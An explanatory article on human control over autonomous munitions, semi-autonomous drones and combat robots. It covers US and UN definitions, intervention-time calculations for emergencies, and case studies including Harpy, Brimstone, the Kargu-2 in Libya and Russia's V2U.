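# Human control of autonomous munitions, semi-autonomous drones and combat robots in emergencies

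## The three kinds of weapon and the emergencies that test control

Autonomous munitions, semi-autonomous drones and combat robots are weapons that carry out part of an attack that people used to carry out. An autonomous munition is a single-use guided weapon that finds and attacks its own target within limits people set before launch. A semi-autonomous drone attacks only targets a person has chosen, although it may steer itself to the target in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). A combat robot is an armed uncrewed ground vehicle or a fixed sentry gun, and can fire repeatedly.

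Human control over such a weapon has two parts. A person decides what the weapon may attack, and a person can still stop or change the attack if that decision turns out to be wrong. The first part is fairly easy to arrange. The second requires time, someone who notices the problem, and often a working radio link, and an emergency can remove any of these. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a lone military lorry, and a bus pulls up beside the lorry while the weapon is in the air. The passengers' survival depends on the last point of intervention, which is the latest moment at which a human command can still prevent the harm. If that moment was the launch, no one can stop the attack when the bus arrives, however careful the commander was.

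### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps: detect an object, identify it, select it for attack, engage it, and assess the result. Military doctrine divides the work more finely, and much of that work falls under selection. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes selection in NATO practice as a long process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates by one criterion after another until they approve some for attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. Its operators define a target profile, such as vehicles of a certain size inside a certain area, and its software searches the sensor data for specific objects that match.

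| Step | Autonomous munition | Semi-autonomous drone | Combat robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The munition's sensors | Operator, software or both | Operator, software or both |
| Identify | Software, by comparison with a stored profile | Operator, often with suggestions from software | Operator or software, depending on the mode |
| Select | Software, within a category that people set | Operator | Operator in remote or semi-autonomous use; software in autonomous use, supervised or not |
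| Engage | The munition | Operator or software steers, after the operator has chosen the target | Operator or software fires |
| Assess | People with other sensors, since the munition has destroyed itself | Operator, or other sensors if the drone was the warhead | Operator or software, before the next shot |

The classification depends on the "select" row. A drone that detects, recognises and tracks by itself is still semi-autonomous as long as a person picks the target.

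### The American definitions

Much of the debate starts from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

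The classification depends heavily on the meaning of "specific target group". The group must be discrete, and the glossary gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class or type of target does not count. An operator who sends a weapon after any tank of a given model has therefore not selected a target in this sense, and the weapon that searches for one is autonomous.

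Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, not a category halfway between autonomous and semi-autonomous. The machine still selects targets, but a person watches, and the design must let that person step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button that works only after the shells have landed does not meet this requirement. The definition covers what the weapon is designed to allow, and it is much harder to determine whether a particular operator can intervene in time during a particular attack.

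The semi-autonomous category includes some weapons that nobody can recall, such as "fire and forget" missiles and munitions that lock on after launch, whose seeker (the homing sensor) switches on in flight and steers towards what it finds in view. These weapons qualify if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. Because the classification depends on probability at launch, it does not change if a fishing boat drifts into the seeker's view ten seconds later, even though the operator may have no way to act. The person supervising an autonomous gun can have more opportunity to intervene.

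### The wording in the United Nations talks

The other vocabulary comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the Review Conference gave the talks until 2028 to work out an instrument but did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees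 progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

People often quote the December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. The adopted version, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is worded differently. The components are now "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

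According to an automatic United Nations transcript (which is not an official record), the Chair explained on the last day of the talks that the new wording, "capable of", applies to everything after it, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. A weapon that could make a lethal attack by itself therefore fits the description even if its owners always have a person approve the target. It also seems to fit if they use it only against empty vehicles, a point that was explicit in the December draft.

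Sari argues in the EJIL: Talk! post that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated", but the Chair thought the meaning had not changed. Sari is worried about networks in which one sensor may find a candidate target, another node may validate it and a third may fire, in a combination that may differ from one attack to the next. This matters for control as well as for the law, because the person who can halt the launcher may not be the person who can see that something is wrong.

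Geneva and Washington largely agree on who selects the targets. The final text refers to a "specific group of targets", and the Chair recorded the understanding that this is a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If people supply only a class of targets and the system works out which members to attack, the system still fits the description of an autonomous weapon. This is the Chair's interpretation and not part of the text itself, but it closes a large gap, because almost every autonomous weapon works from a category that some person chose.

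### Sorting a real weapon

The three kinds of weapon do not form a single scale, because their names describe different things. "Autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" refer to who selects the target, while "combat robot" refers to a type of machine. The same armed tracked vehicle may be under remote control at one time and select its own targets at another, with or without a supervisor. "Loitering munition" also names a type of machine, a munition that flies over an area for minutes or hours before it attacks, and it may be autonomous or operator-controlled.

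It is therefore useful to class a weapon by the mode in which it attacks, regardless of its shape or its maker's label. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while a review of the directive was pending, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as supervised by an operator, and by some measures they could count as autonomous. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. In that mode the drones are semi-autonomous, and they would no longer be if their owners dropped that requirement.

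The rule classifies weapons differently from the Geneva text, which uses capability, and sometimes differently from the directive, which defines its semi-autonomous category by intention. Those tests suit regulators, who have to decide about a weapon before anyone uses it, but judging control over a single attack requires knowing what the machine was doing at the time.

Just Security also describes a case that is hard to classify under any of the definitions. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. At launch this was plainly a semi-autonomous attack on a specific target group. If the drones have followed each tank throughout, it arguably still is. If they now search the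 area for anything that looks like a tank of that model, they are selecting targets by type and the human selection no longer applies. Under the rule above, the attack has then become autonomous, even though nobody switched the drones to a different mode.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much writing on the subject instead describes the human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's decision before it attacks a target. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, no one intervenes after activation. Just Security notes that "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" the operator-supervised one.

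Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the phrases. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he is defending his own text, but his objection is serious. Talk of a loop implies continuous human oversight, which many conventional weapons have never had. His example is a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with image-recognition software and that nobody can overrule after launch. A commander would still have authorised the use of force and a pilot would still have fired, as with the radar-guided missiles already in service. Horowitz adds that "in the loop" can refer to the person at the controls or to the commander who approved the mission, and that officials switch between the two meanings. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a person can exercise before launch, and it never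 uses the phrase "in the loop".

The Geneva talks involve a similar dispute. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a standard that varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, writes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report also treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, but complains that references to predictability and reliability disappeared. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that it did not read the wording on human control and judgement as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

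Horowitz is right about the phrases, but his comparison with older missiles is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about the time after launch. A pilot who fires at an aircraft he has picked out has judged that aircraft, while a commander who releases a searching missile has judged only a category of target and an area, before the missile finds a particular object. AP reports a related point from the International Committee of the Red Cross, that a bullet has a distinct and predictable path while an autonomous weapon can be unpredictable. No one oversees either kind of weapon in flight, but more is still undecided when oversight of the autonomous one ends. Horowitz also puts much weight on accountability, which settles who answers for a wrong attack but does not prevent it.

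### Four emergencies and four interventions

Four kinds of event test human control. The first is a sudden or massed attack, which leaves the defender too little time to respond or brings in more weapons at once than the defender can handle one by one (a saturation attack). The danger may be firing too late, and a warship might be lost if a person insisted on approving every shot. Horowitz describes how a warship's crew can switch the Phalanx gun to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track.

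In the second kind of emergency, something changes at the target after launch, as when the bus arrives or the soldiers surrender. The weapon may be working perfectly, but the decision to use it is out of date. The third is a lost link, when jamming, terrain, distance or a fault cuts communication between operator and weapon. The weapon may then carry on, wait, turn back or destroy itself, depending on how its designers programmed it. The fourth is a malfunction or a misidentification. This kind can be the hardest to catch, because a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a lorry may also report it to the operator as a lorry.

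The US Department of Defense groups most of the last three under "failure", together with decoys, coding errors, human error and surprises on the battlefield. Separating them helps because they need different remedies. A better radio, for example, won't correct a misidentification that no one has noticed. They also arrive together, since an enemy who launches a massed attack will probably jam the radios too.

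The harm to avoid is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The directive's definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. It adds that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging. This matters in a massed attack, where holding fire also leads to casualties.

A person has four ways to intervene:

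- Withhold: do not launch, or do not fire. While the weapon is still on its launcher this takes no more than a decision.
- Redirect: send a weapon that is already on its way to another target, or to a place where it can wait.
- Abort: end an engagement that has begun.
- Deactivate: switch off the weapon, or its ability to attack, so that it cannot start another engagement.

Aborting is easily confused with deactivating, and for a robot the difference can be fatal. An operator who aborts one engagement still has an armed robot in the field, and in an autonomous mode it may select a target again a moment later. The distinction hardly matters for a munition in its final dive, and even after a successful abort, the munition still contains explosives and has to come down somewhere.

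Some of these abilities appear in official texts. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" would allow states to rely on a timer instead of a person. A timer that destroys a munition after thirty minutes reduces the harm it can do, but would not protect a bus that arrives in the tenth minute.

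## How to work out the seconds a human has

Whether a person can withhold, redirect, abort or deactivate in time depends on two durations. The time available runs from the moment the problem becomes visible, to a person or a sensor, until the last point of intervention. The time needed is a sum:

time needed = noticing + signal delay to the operator + deciding + signal delay back + the weapon's response

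Intervention is possible only if the time needed is smaller than the time available.

It is easy to misjudge when the time available starts and ends. It starts when the problem becomes visible, which may be well after the problem arises. If the software has mistaken a bus for a lorry and nothing on the screen suggests otherwise, the time available is zero, however slowly the weapon flies. The deadline in this sum is the latest moment at which the command can take effect at the weapon. The operator has to send the command earlier, to allow for the signal delay back to the weapon and the weapon's response time. A sum that uses the operator's deadline instead must leave out those two delays, or it will count them twice.

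*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same interval for cyber weapons, from when an action becomes observable to when it becomes irreversible. But the paper makes this interval one of five components in a weighted score, with an illustrative weight of 0.10. A weapon with zero for time and full marks for everything else would score 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875 in one of the paper's worked cases. The paper also requires a check of each component, and for time that check matters more than the total, because an operator who has no time to press a stop button cannot stop the weapon with it.

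### Human response and link delay

Studies of drone pilots avoiding other aircraft give a usable measure of how long people take to notice and decide. *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons with Different Low Size, Weight and Power Sensor* (Monk, 2020) reports a NASA simulation with nine active-duty pilots. They took about 7 seconds to send the aircraft a command after an alert to manoeuvre at once, and about 10 seconds after a milder caution. A companion study with twelve pilots, *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues), found times of about 8.5 and 12.5 seconds respectively.

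Applying these figures to weapons assumes that operators would respond as quickly as the pilots did, but they could be faster or slower. An abort button is quicker to use than a control for setting a new heading. But the pilots relied mostly on an alarm to alert them, and the operator of an attacking drone may have to spot the bus unaided. The pilots in the companion study called their performance "as good as it gets" and expected long shifts, link delay and busier radio traffic to slow them down in real flights.

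Getting a second person's agreement takes more time. After a caution, the pilots were supposed to get an air traffic controller's approval before turning, a step that planners generally assume takes at least 15 seconds. They got it before only 51% or 64% of manoeuvres, depending on how the alerts were set. When they didn't, it was often because the situation became urgent before the controller had answered. A weapon operator who must consult a commander faces a similar delay.

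A machine can take longer to respond than the person controlling it. In Monk's simulation, aircraft turned at 7 degrees per second and the average avoiding turn was 99 degrees, so a typical turn took about 14 seconds, twice as long as pilots took to respond to an urgent alert. Pilots lost safe separation in 73% of conflicts with less than 25 seconds of warning, but in only 2% of those with 25 seconds or more.

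Link delay varies widely. Over ten metres, *AirSwarm* (2025) measured about 0.03 seconds for a command to reach a small drone and 0.17 seconds for its video to return. The camera and goggles in *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) cut the video delay to about 0.05 seconds. Beyond line of sight, the usual delay is 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, according to Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, which cites a 2005 Dutch report. The video and the command are both delayed, so the total is 0.5 to 2 seconds. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a Predator squadron commander spoke of a six-second satellite delay, but that account is old and second-hand. Newer links may be faster. In SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023), the Reaper's manufacturer said that low-orbit satellites cut the delay significantly.

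Simply adding the link delay is reasonable for a stop button but too optimistic if the operator has to steer. Thirtyacre put 29 fighter pilots through simulated dogfights with different delays, and the pilots overshot their turns and lost control of their speed. He estimates that in a high-speed fight, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowers a pilot's score by about 0.4 points, on a scale from −1 for the worst position to 1 for the best.

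### A missile over the horizon

A warship's time to defend itself starts when the incoming missile rises above the radar horizon. The distance depends on the height of the radar and the height of the missile:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height in m + √missile height in m)

The formula comes from the geometry of a sphere. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers set R to four thirds of the Earth's real radius, or about 8,500 km. With h in metres, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is then 4.12√h. The formula adds the horizon distances of the radar and the missile because, at the longest range, the line between them just touches the sea. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* gives the same rule in nautical miles and feet, with a constant of 1.23. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon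 Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* adds that unusual layers of air can lengthen or shorten the range.

For a radar on a 20 m mast and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile covers that in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 m/s. Published estimates are similar. Defencyclopedia's *How to shoot down anti ship missiles part 2 detection using radars* (2014) gives 60 to 120 seconds for subsonic missiles and 20 to 40 for supersonic ones, though it is a blog post and so only a rough check. QinetiQ's *Aerial targets*, a manufacturer's page, gives a typical time of less than a minute for crews facing sea-skimming missiles at two to four times the speed of sound.

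A taller mast adds only a little time. Ten more metres add about 4 km, which gives 14 more seconds against the slow missile and less than 5 against the fast one.

The crew has only part of the 92 or 31 seconds to decide. Assume the radar takes 5 seconds to detect the missile and confirm its track, the interceptor averages 600 m/s, and it must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship. The slow missile reaches the 3 km mark after 82 seconds and the fast one after 27. Detection takes 5 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight another 5. With the slow missile, that leaves a person about 72 seconds to notice and decide, and with the fast one about 17. The operator is on board, so link delay hardly matters. Seventeen seconds is enough for a 7-second response, but not if 15 seconds of consultation are added.

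### Several missiles and one person

Suppose eight fast missiles appear together and one person must approve each shot. The interceptors can fly at the same time, but the operator can only approve them one at a time. If each approval takes 7 seconds, the operator finishes the first at 7 seconds and the second at 14, but the third would come at 21, after the 17 seconds have run out. No interceptor is launched at the other six missiles, even if the operator makes no mistakes and the launcher is full. Against slow missiles, the same person could approve ten shots.

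Spacing the missiles out helps the defender only if the gaps are at least as long as the time the operator needs for each approval. If an approval takes 7 seconds and a fast missile appears every 4 seconds, the operator falls another 3 seconds behind with each missile, and the fifth approval comes too late. These calculations also leave out the time needed to check whether the first interceptor hit.

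More operators would shorten the queue, but four people would have to divide the eight missiles perfectly between them. Software can also rank the threats. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a program trained to rank the drones in a swarm, showing which ones an operator or a downstream controller should deal with first. Ranking can change which missiles go unanswered, but it reduces their number only if it also makes each approval quicker.

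People may cope with several machines better than a strict queue suggests. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes a NASA simulation in which sixteen pilots each controlled one, three or five aircraft. They kept a safe distance from other traffic throughout, but their efficiency at the mission fell drastically. Unlike those pilots, someone approving shots against a massed attack has no other work to neglect.

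The operator could instead approve engaging the whole raid with one decision rather than eight. If the approval covers eight particular tracks already on the screen, a person has still selected the targets and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If it covers anything that approaches from the north in the next two minutes, the software selects the targets, and the crew has avoided the queue of decisions by switching to an autonomous mode.

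### A drone's last 300 metres, and a bullet

In an attack, the danger is usually that nobody stops the weapon in time. Suppose a drone is flying at 25 m/s towards the lorry from the opening example, and the bus comes into view when the drone is 300 m away, 12 seconds before impact. If the operator needs 7 seconds, a short-range link adds 0.2 seconds and the drone takes 2 seconds to turn away, stopping the attack takes 9.2 seconds and the passengers survive.

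The margin is small. A slow satellite link raises the sum to 11 seconds, and using the companion study's 8.5-second response as well raises it to 12.5, so the abort arrives too late. A six-second link delay would make a timely abort impossible even with the faster response. At 25 m/s, the drone travels 230 m in 9.2 seconds, so an operator on the short-range link can't save a bus that appears when the drone is closer than that.

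A bullet at 800 m/s crosses 200 m in a quarter of a second. No one can react in that time or recall a bullet, so the last chance to intervene is the moment of firing. Some defensive systems work almost as fast. A German system that protects vehicles by launching grenades at incoming missiles reacts in less than 0.4 seconds, according to Technology and Society. A person can decide whether to switch it on, but cannot approve each launch.

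The examples use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of radar and missile | 20 m and 5 m | Assumed; Defencyclopedia has missiles at 5 to 10 m |
| Missile speeds | 300 and 900 m/s | Assumed; 900 m/s is within QinetiQ's range |
| Radar detection and tracking | 5 s | Assumed |
| Interceptor | 600 m/s, hitting 3 km out | Assumed |
| Noticing and deciding | 7 s, or 8.5 s | Measured in simulators by Monk and by Monk and colleagues; assumed to hold for weapons |
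| Consulting a second person | 15 s | Planning assumption in aviation, borrowed here |
| Link delay, both directions | 0.2 s at short range; 0.5 to 2 s by satellite | Measured in *AirSwarm* over 10 m; reported by Thirtyacre |
| Drone | 25 m/s, visible problem at 300 m, 2 s to turn away | Assumed |
| Bullet | 800 m/s over 200 m | Assumed |

The human figures are averages, so many responses will be slower. Someone who needs to rely on an abort should use a slow response time in the calculation. A later section covers how real crews have performed.

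### Consent and veto

When the time needed exceeds the time available, the outcome depends on what the weapon does if nobody responds. Under a consent rule (a human "in the loop"), it does not fire without approval. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons work under a veto rule (a human "on the loop"), so they fire unless someone objects in time.

In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated the defence of a coast against a small drone, with a rule that the system needed human consent to send an interceptor. A program stood in for the human supervisor and approved after a set delay. The system sent an interceptor in all 20 runs at each delay of 0, 5 and 10 seconds, but never at 20 seconds. A camera kept the intruder in view for about 8.5 seconds and each confirmation of the threat stayed valid for 10, so after about 18.5 seconds there was no valid threat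 left to approve. The time available is partly a design choice, because the 10 seconds were a software setting. A longer setting would give a person more time, at the risk of acting on an outdated picture.

The two rules go wrong in opposite cases:

| If time runs out | The target is a real threat | The target is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | The threat gets through | No one fires |
| Veto rule | The weapon engages the threat | The weapon attacks the wrong target |

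The better default depends on how likely the target is to be hostile and how bad each mistake would be. The case for a veto rule is strong when a ship is under missile attack, since an unanswered missile may sink it. An attack on a lone lorry can usually wait, so the case for a consent rule is much stronger. Jamming, like a slow operator, blocks the approval under a consent rule and the objection under a veto rule.

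Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects both consent and veto when software has picked the target. He argues that people asked to approve a computer's choice tend to accept it without looking for contrary evidence, and that a short veto period adds time pressure while making attack the default. He wants a person to deliberate about each target before any attack begins. That is reasonable for the lorry but impossible for eight missiles at 900 m/s, and a ship that followed it would not fire at most of them. His objection to consent still holds for the missiles, because an operator who approves every shot within 7 seconds may be checking very little.

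To veto a shot, the operator must also be able to respond before the weapon fires. If a weapon shows the operator its target 5 seconds before firing and the operator needs 7 seconds to respond, the operator cannot stop that shot, and the weapon is effectively unsupervised for that engagement even if someone is watching the screen.

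## Autonomous munitions: control that ends at or soon after launch

Many autonomous munitions have no operator's screen. The crew makes its decisions on the ground before launch, and the munition then flies, searches and attacks with no link to anyone. The classic example is Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and the way the weapon works supports that claim.

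### One attack, step by step

Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, describe Harpy from brochures, press reports and other open sources. They warn that they have not seen any of the weapons they list being tested or used. By their account, an attack goes roughly as follows.

The crew loads a target profile, which for Harpy is a set of radio frequencies that enemy radars use, and sets the area where the munition will search. Harpy has a range of 200 km and can stay in the air for nine hours, so a time limit only makes a difference if it is shorter than nine hours. The munition launches from a canister on a truck, flies to the area and circles, listening for signals. When it picks one up, its software compares the signal with the loaded frequencies. If they match, the munition homes in on the transmitter, dives and explodes without anyone confirming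 the match.

The crew doesn't need to know that there is a radar in the area. IAI advertises that Harpy needs no "prior intelligence on the target's location". At launch, people have decided only what type of radar to attack and where to search for it. The munition's actual target depends on who switches on a transmitter there in the next few hours.

Without a data link, the operator cannot intervene after launch. With a link and a camera, the operator can intervene until early in the dive at the latest. Suppose the munition dives 1,000 m at 100 m/s, which takes 10 seconds. With the same response, link and turning times as for the drone and the bus, an abort over a short-range link takes 9.2 seconds, so the problem must be visible within the first 0.8 seconds of the dive. Over a slow satellite link, an abort takes 11 seconds, so the problem must be visible before the dive starts. The operator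 therefore has the best chance of preventing a mistake while the munition is still circling.

A munition can also fly out of range of its data link and be beyond anyone's control for most of its flight. Line-of-sight radio reaches only as far as the horizon, and the formula for a warship's radar horizon gives the distance. For a ground antenna on a 10 m mast and a munition flying at 100 m, the range is 4.12 × (√10 + √100), or about 54 km, which the munition covers in 18 minutes at 50 m/s. Hills would shorten the range. Climbing to 3,000 m would extend it to about 240 km but make the munition easier to detect.

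### Harop, Mini Harpy and Brimstone

Harop, a later IAI munition, adds a camera and an operator, who watches the video and chooses the target. Used this way, it is semi-autonomous. IAI advertises that the operator can also break off an attack and send Harop back to circling. A buyer should ask how late in the dive the operator can do this, and which communications link carries the command.

Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports that IAI's Mini Harpy combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with Harop's operator-guided camera. According to a press account that Watts and Bode cite, it can attack fully autonomously with the radar seeker, while an operator guides it when it uses the camera. An IAI manager said that the company designed it for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. This creates pressure to use the autonomous mode, because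 a person who needs 7 seconds to respond cannot approve an attack on a radar that transmits for 4 seconds, unless the munition can store the signal's location.

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles, uses its own radar to find targets. In its autonomous mode, the crew sets a search area. The missile ignores anything it passes on the way there, then scans the ground, compares the radar echoes with stored vehicle patterns and attacks a match. If it finds none, it destroys itself. Later versions add a laser seeker, so a person can mark one vehicle with a beam. That person may be able to divert the missile by moving the beam to empty ground, which makes the laser a kind of control link.

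The American directive could class the same Brimstone shot as semi-autonomous or autonomous, though nobody can recall the missile in either case. If the crew has seen a particular column of tanks and sets the search area so that the seeker will very probably find only those tanks, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon that locks on after launch. It is autonomous if the crew wants it to hit whatever armour is in the area.

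| Weapon and mode | What people decide before launch | What picks the object to attack | Last point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, no data link | Radar frequencies, search area | Software | Launch |
| Harop, camera | Area to patrol | Operator, on video | During the dive, by the maker's account, if the link holds |
| Mini Harpy, radar seeker | Type of signal, area | Software | Launch, unless an operator has a working abort |
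| Brimstone, autonomous mode | Vehicle patterns, search area | Software | Launch |
| Brimstone, laser | The vehicle to mark | Person with the laser | Late in the flight, by moving the beam |

### Limits in place of intervention

If nobody can intervene after launch, human control depends on limits set beforehand. Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a 2021 statement in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the limits it wants. They cover the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapon may be used, such as places without civilians. The ICRC also wants human supervision with timely intervention, which is impossible without a communication link to the munition. It said these proposals matched current military practice.

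A narrow target type is the most useful of these limits. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in The Verge's article on the same case, observes that a child walking down the street isn't carrying a high-powered radar. A camera with image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. But a narrow target type doesn't account for what surrounds the target. The original Harpy has a radio seeker and no camera, so it receives the same signal from a radar beside a block of flats as from one in an empty field.

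Limits on area and time keep the munition from operating in places or at times that nobody has checked. The risk grows as the area gets larger and the period gets longer. An area limit also depends on navigation, because a munition that jamming prevents from determining its position may leave the area without detecting that it has.

Designers also have to decide what a munition does if it finds no target. It can self-destruct by setting off its own warhead, or self-deactivate by becoming unable to explode, for example when a battery that the fuse needs runs flat. Treaty rules on landmines use both terms. Self-destruction leaves less explosive for people to find later, but the blast and fragments hit whatever is below. Self-deactivation avoids the blast but leaves explosive in the wreck. Either mechanism can fail. Watts and Bode report that crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer version of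 the Harpy, to ditch in a chosen area or attack a secondary target if it can't find the first. Ditching ends the danger in that area, but attacking a secondary target adds a strike hours after anyone last looked at it.

Some munitions can also break off an attack by themselves. According to press reports that Watts and Bode cite, Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a munition much like Harpy, can abort its attack and go back to circling when the radar switches off. This protects people near the radar only if its crew turns it off in time, so a bus that stops next to a transmitting radar is still in danger. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) defines a lethal autonomous weapon more strictly, requiring that the machine be able to abort an engagement itself, for example because of civilian casualties. A weapon that senses only radio signals can't abort for that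 reason, so this definition leaves out some of the weapons that most need limits.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous reported attack on people by an autonomous munition took place in Libya, but it may not have been autonomous. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) listed the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter munition from the Turkish company STM, among the weapons that Turkey had transferred to the Tripoli government's forces in breach of the arms embargo. In a disputed passage reprinted by Rešlová, about an offensive that began in March 2020, the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that these systems were programmed to attack targets "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

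The "or" in this wording means that any particular strike may have come from an ordinary remotely piloted drone. The second phrase describes what the software allowed, so the munitions may still have had a link when they attacked. The Verge noted that the panel did not say whether the attacks took place without a connection, or say outright that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also finds no definite statement in the panel's text that these weapons killed people. The Verge took a remark about "significant casualties" to refer to the retreating forces, but the panel's text says the Pantsir air-defence systems suffered them.

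STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said that the Turkish Armed Forces have an unambiguous procedure for the final order. Neither statement establishes what happened. Güleryüz described how STM intends people to use the weapon, and Demir described a Turkish military procedure that would have bound Libyan forces only if Turkish personnel were in charge of the munitions.

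STM's advertising had also suggested more independence than its denial did. The Verge quotes the company as saying that the Kargu-2 used "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" against targets including people. In a 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, Watts and Bode write that most makers of loitering munitions say a human controls the release of force, while some also hint that their weapons could attack without one. More recently, STM has called a version of the Kargu "fully autonomous", but that version has a radio-frequency seeker that homes in on radio transmitters, and the claim is not evidence of what happened in Libya in 2020.

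Kallenborn thought the panel's report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought only that the Kargu-2 could have been used that way. McDonald's reading is closer to the evidence because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not it is operating autonomously. The munition's settings or a record of its radio traffic could show which mode it was in, but neither has become public.

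### Russia's V2U

The evidence about Russia's V2U, a propeller-driven loitering munition, is better because Ukrainians have recovered the hardware. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The recovered drones carried a Jetson Orin module, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software in flight. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that such a computer can pick out targets only if its software has been trained effectively.

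At that stage the hardware also allowed for a remote pilot. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the V2U had a mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card, and that an operator could fly it by video. With this hardware, the drone might select targets by itself or an operator might select them.

Later finds made the second possibility less likely. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study from a Washington research institute, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

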